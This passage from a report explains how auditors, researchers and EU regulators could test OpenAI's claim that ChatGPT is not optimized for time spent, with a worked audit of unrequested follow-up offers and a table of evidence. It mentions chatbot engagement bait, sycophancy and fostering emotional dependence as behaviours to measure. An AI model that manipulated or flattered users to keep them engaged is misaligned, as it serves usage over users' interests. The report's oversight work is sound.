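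Both DarkBench and EUDAIMONIA also tested bare models, without the standing instructions that OpenAI gives ChatGPT. Those instructions can change the chatbot's manner overnight, as they did when OpenAI first tried to correct HH's behavior. Testing ChatGPT as users experience it would require going through the app.

### An audit of one update

In March 2026 OpenAI told users that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant would cut back on teasing endings such as "if you want" and "you'll never believe". Users had complained that these endings were annoying and meant to drive engagement, according to the news aggregator Particle.news. The change counts somewhat in OpenAI's favor, but it would count for more if the endings had been raising usage. Some users said they had stopped using ChatGPT because of them, so removing them may have both benefited users and increased usage.

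An auditor could check for such endings after any update. Suppose she collects 1,000 finished tasks from the weeks before an update and another 1,000 from the weeks after it, and looks at the reply that completed each one. Before the update, 40% of those replies ended with an unrequested offer to continue. Afterward, 46% did. The standard error measures how much the gap between two such samples would vary by luck alone:

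- combined share: (400 + 460) ÷ 2,000 = 0.43
- standard error: √(0.43 × 0.57 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.022
- gap in standard errors: 0.06 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 2.7

If nothing had changed, a gap this large would appear by chance in fewer than one in a hundred audits. The auditor can be fairly confident that ChatGPT's behavior changed, although the true increase could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points.

It is better for her to take only one task from each person. If the 1,000 tasks came from 200 people with five each, and replies to the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the gap would fall from 2.7 standard errors to about 2.0. The mix of tasks should also match, because ChatGPT is more likely to end a reply with a follow-up offer when the task is a recipe than when it is a currency conversion. And if she checks nine behaviors instead of one, she has nine chances to find a gap that is due to luck.

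Even if she has done all this properly, she still doesn't know why the offers increased, because any of three causes would produce the same 46%. Training on thumbs-up ratings may have favored offers by accident. OpenAI's staff may have wanted ChatGPT to be more forthcoming. Someone who has just had her lab results explained may be glad of an offer to draft questions for the doctor. Or the company may have tested two versions and chosen the one with more offers because people stayed longer.

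A survey would narrow this down. If most people who accepted an offer were later glad they had, the offers are an improvement. If most regretted the time they spent, the offers made ChatGPT worse for users, though possibly by accident. Publishing the result would help more, because OpenAI would then know about it. If OpenAI kept the offers despite evidence that they wasted people's time, outsiders could observe a decision in which usage and benefit to users conflict.

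### The records inside OpenAI

The most direct evidence of motive is in OpenAI's own files. Its release criteria would show which measures a new version must pass and which break ties. Team goals would show whether anyone has a target for how much time users spend in ChatGPT. The training signals would show whether the model is rewarded for long conversations, although this can happen indirectly, for instance if users give more thumbs up to replies that invite another message.

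A/B results are probably the most valuable evidence, because they include the versions OpenAI rejected. Suppose one year had 20 tests in which one version completed more tasks and the other kept people using ChatGPT longer. OpenAI's claim to "care more" about task success would look well founded if it released the more useful version in 18 of them, but would be hard to defend if it did so in 9. An outsider would need to see all 20 results, because a company could pick two flattering examples from almost any record.

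OpenAI could publish informative comparisons without releasing raw figures. *Sports Agent* (2026), a paper on a chatbot that answers questions about sports data, compares two versions of the system but withholds all absolute values to protect privacy and commercial secrets. Questions per user rose to 1.36 times the earlier level, and the share of users who came back exactly seven days later rose to 2.39 times. A ratio doesn't show the starting point, so 2.39 times could mean a rise from 2% to 5% or from 20% to 48%. The paper also treats longer conversations as an improvement without showing that anyone got better answers. For a similar disclosure to be useful, OpenAI would have to include a figure for task success.

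OpenAI already publishes some relevant test results. An addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the document that describes the model's safety testing, gives scores for emotional reliance. OpenAI built that test from cases its models were handling badly and warned that the error rates don't represent normal use. The scores can show whether one model does better than another on hard cases, but not how many people ChatGPT encourages to depend on it.

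### Who can demand the records

In the United States, outsiders could check these statements through the investigations and lawsuits already under way. Much of what lawyers obtain stays confidential unless a case goes to trial, as one against Meta did, and a settlement can keep it confidential permanently. If OpenAI goes public, its filings may define some of the usage measures it relies on.

The European Union can ask for more without first alleging deception. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot designated this way. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function.

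As of early December 2026, the extra duties do not apply yet, because OpenAI has until the end of the month to comply, PPC Land (2026) reported. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including harm to users' mental well-being, according to Euronext. It must also undergo independent audits. The Commission will be able to investigate and impose fines of up to 6% of annual global turnover, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*. OpenAI was taking in $50 billion a year this autumn, so the maximum fine would be $3 billion.

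Article 40 of the Act is the most promising part for outsiders. It lets researchers vetted by regulators request a company's internal data to study these risks and judge whether the company's remedies are adequate. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) cites the precedent of AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that is using this access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could similarly ask OpenAI for the results of A/B tests in which a version of ChatGPT affected both the length of visits and signs of emotional dependence.

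Unvetted researchers have a right only to data that are publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. These data will not help much here, because most ChatGPT activity is in private conversations.

It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The designation rests on web search, and many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service. They think ChatGPT's chat function arguably counts as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but the Commission has not settled this. If OpenAI successfully disputed it, the law would cover ChatGPT's search function but not the chat function, which is the part people become attached to.

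Even with full coverage, the auditors' job will be to check whether OpenAI meets its duties under the Act, not whether it keeps the promises on its blog. A researcher would have to present time spent on ChatGPT as a risk to well-being to get the same records.

### Adler's demand and OpenAI's likely objections

Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, has argued that the company should report publicly on mental health risks without waiting to be forced. He was responding to an October 2025 post in which Altman gave assurances about mental health and announced a plan to allow erotica for verified adults. In a New York Times essay, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, Adler wrote that if OpenAI really believed it was ready for that, it should "prove it". He called for regular reports, perhaps every quarter, and noted that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish such reports on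 other safety matters.

Adler's strongest criticism is that when OpenAI published figures on how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking, it gave none for earlier months, so readers couldn't tell whether anything had improved. Deepfake Watch made the same complaint. The same applies to time spent. Monthly figures for how long people use ChatGPT, covering several model updates, could be much more informative than a single figure. Adler was writing about OpenAI's mental health claims, not this promise, but both are assurances about internal practice from a company that holds nearly all the evidence.

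OpenAI would probably object first that giving auditors people's conversations would betray users who tell ChatGPT things they tell no one else. That is a good reason not to release chats, but OpenAI already publishes totals in a way that protects privacy. It adds random noise to every figure in Signals and withholds any count of 100 messages or fewer, according to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*. The noise makes it hard to infer anything about a particular person, but it should not hide a six-point rise in unrequested offers, which would be 60,000 messages in a sample of a million.

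OpenAI's objection about trade secrets would be stronger. The weights on its training signals cost a great deal to work out, and a rival could learn from its failed experiments. Detailed criteria might also encourage staff to meet the wording of the test rather than its purpose. But OpenAI could show the records to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and let the auditor publish only the conclusion. Or OpenAI could publish its tests a year late, when the models in them are obsolete. It has little reason to keep secret whether it has a target for minutes of use, since it has already told the public that it doesn't optimize for time.

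Behavior tests, at least, are cheap enough that cost is a poor reason not to run them. Adler wrote that OpenAI could have tested the April 2025 update for sycophancy with less than $10 worth of computing power.

### Which evidence would test which claim

| Claim | Best evidence | Who holds it | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI does not optimize for time spent | Training signals, team goals and release records since January 2026 | OpenAI; courts and regulators can demand them | Longer use earned a reward in training, counted in favor of a release or appeared as a target |
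| Task success matters more than time | Every A/B test in which the two conflicted | OpenAI; possibly vetted researchers in the EU | OpenAI usually released the version that kept people longer |
| Less time is often a sign that ChatGPT worked | Length of visits, matched with surveys some days later | Researchers with donated logs; OpenAI for larger samples | For similar tasks, people with shorter visits usually got less done |
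| Return visits show that ChatGPT is useful | Surveys of frequent users, and trials of limits that users can easily remove | OpenAI for trials; anyone for surveys | Frequent users get no more done and would rather come less often |
| Holding people's attention is not a goal | Audits of finished tasks before and after updates, read alongside release records | Anyone for the audits; OpenAI for the records | Unrequested offers increase, and the records show that OpenAI kept them because people stayed longer |
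| Concerns about behavior can block a launch despite good A/B results | Launch reviews, including objections that managers overruled | OpenAI | OpenAI released a version over a serious recorded objection because its usage figures were good |
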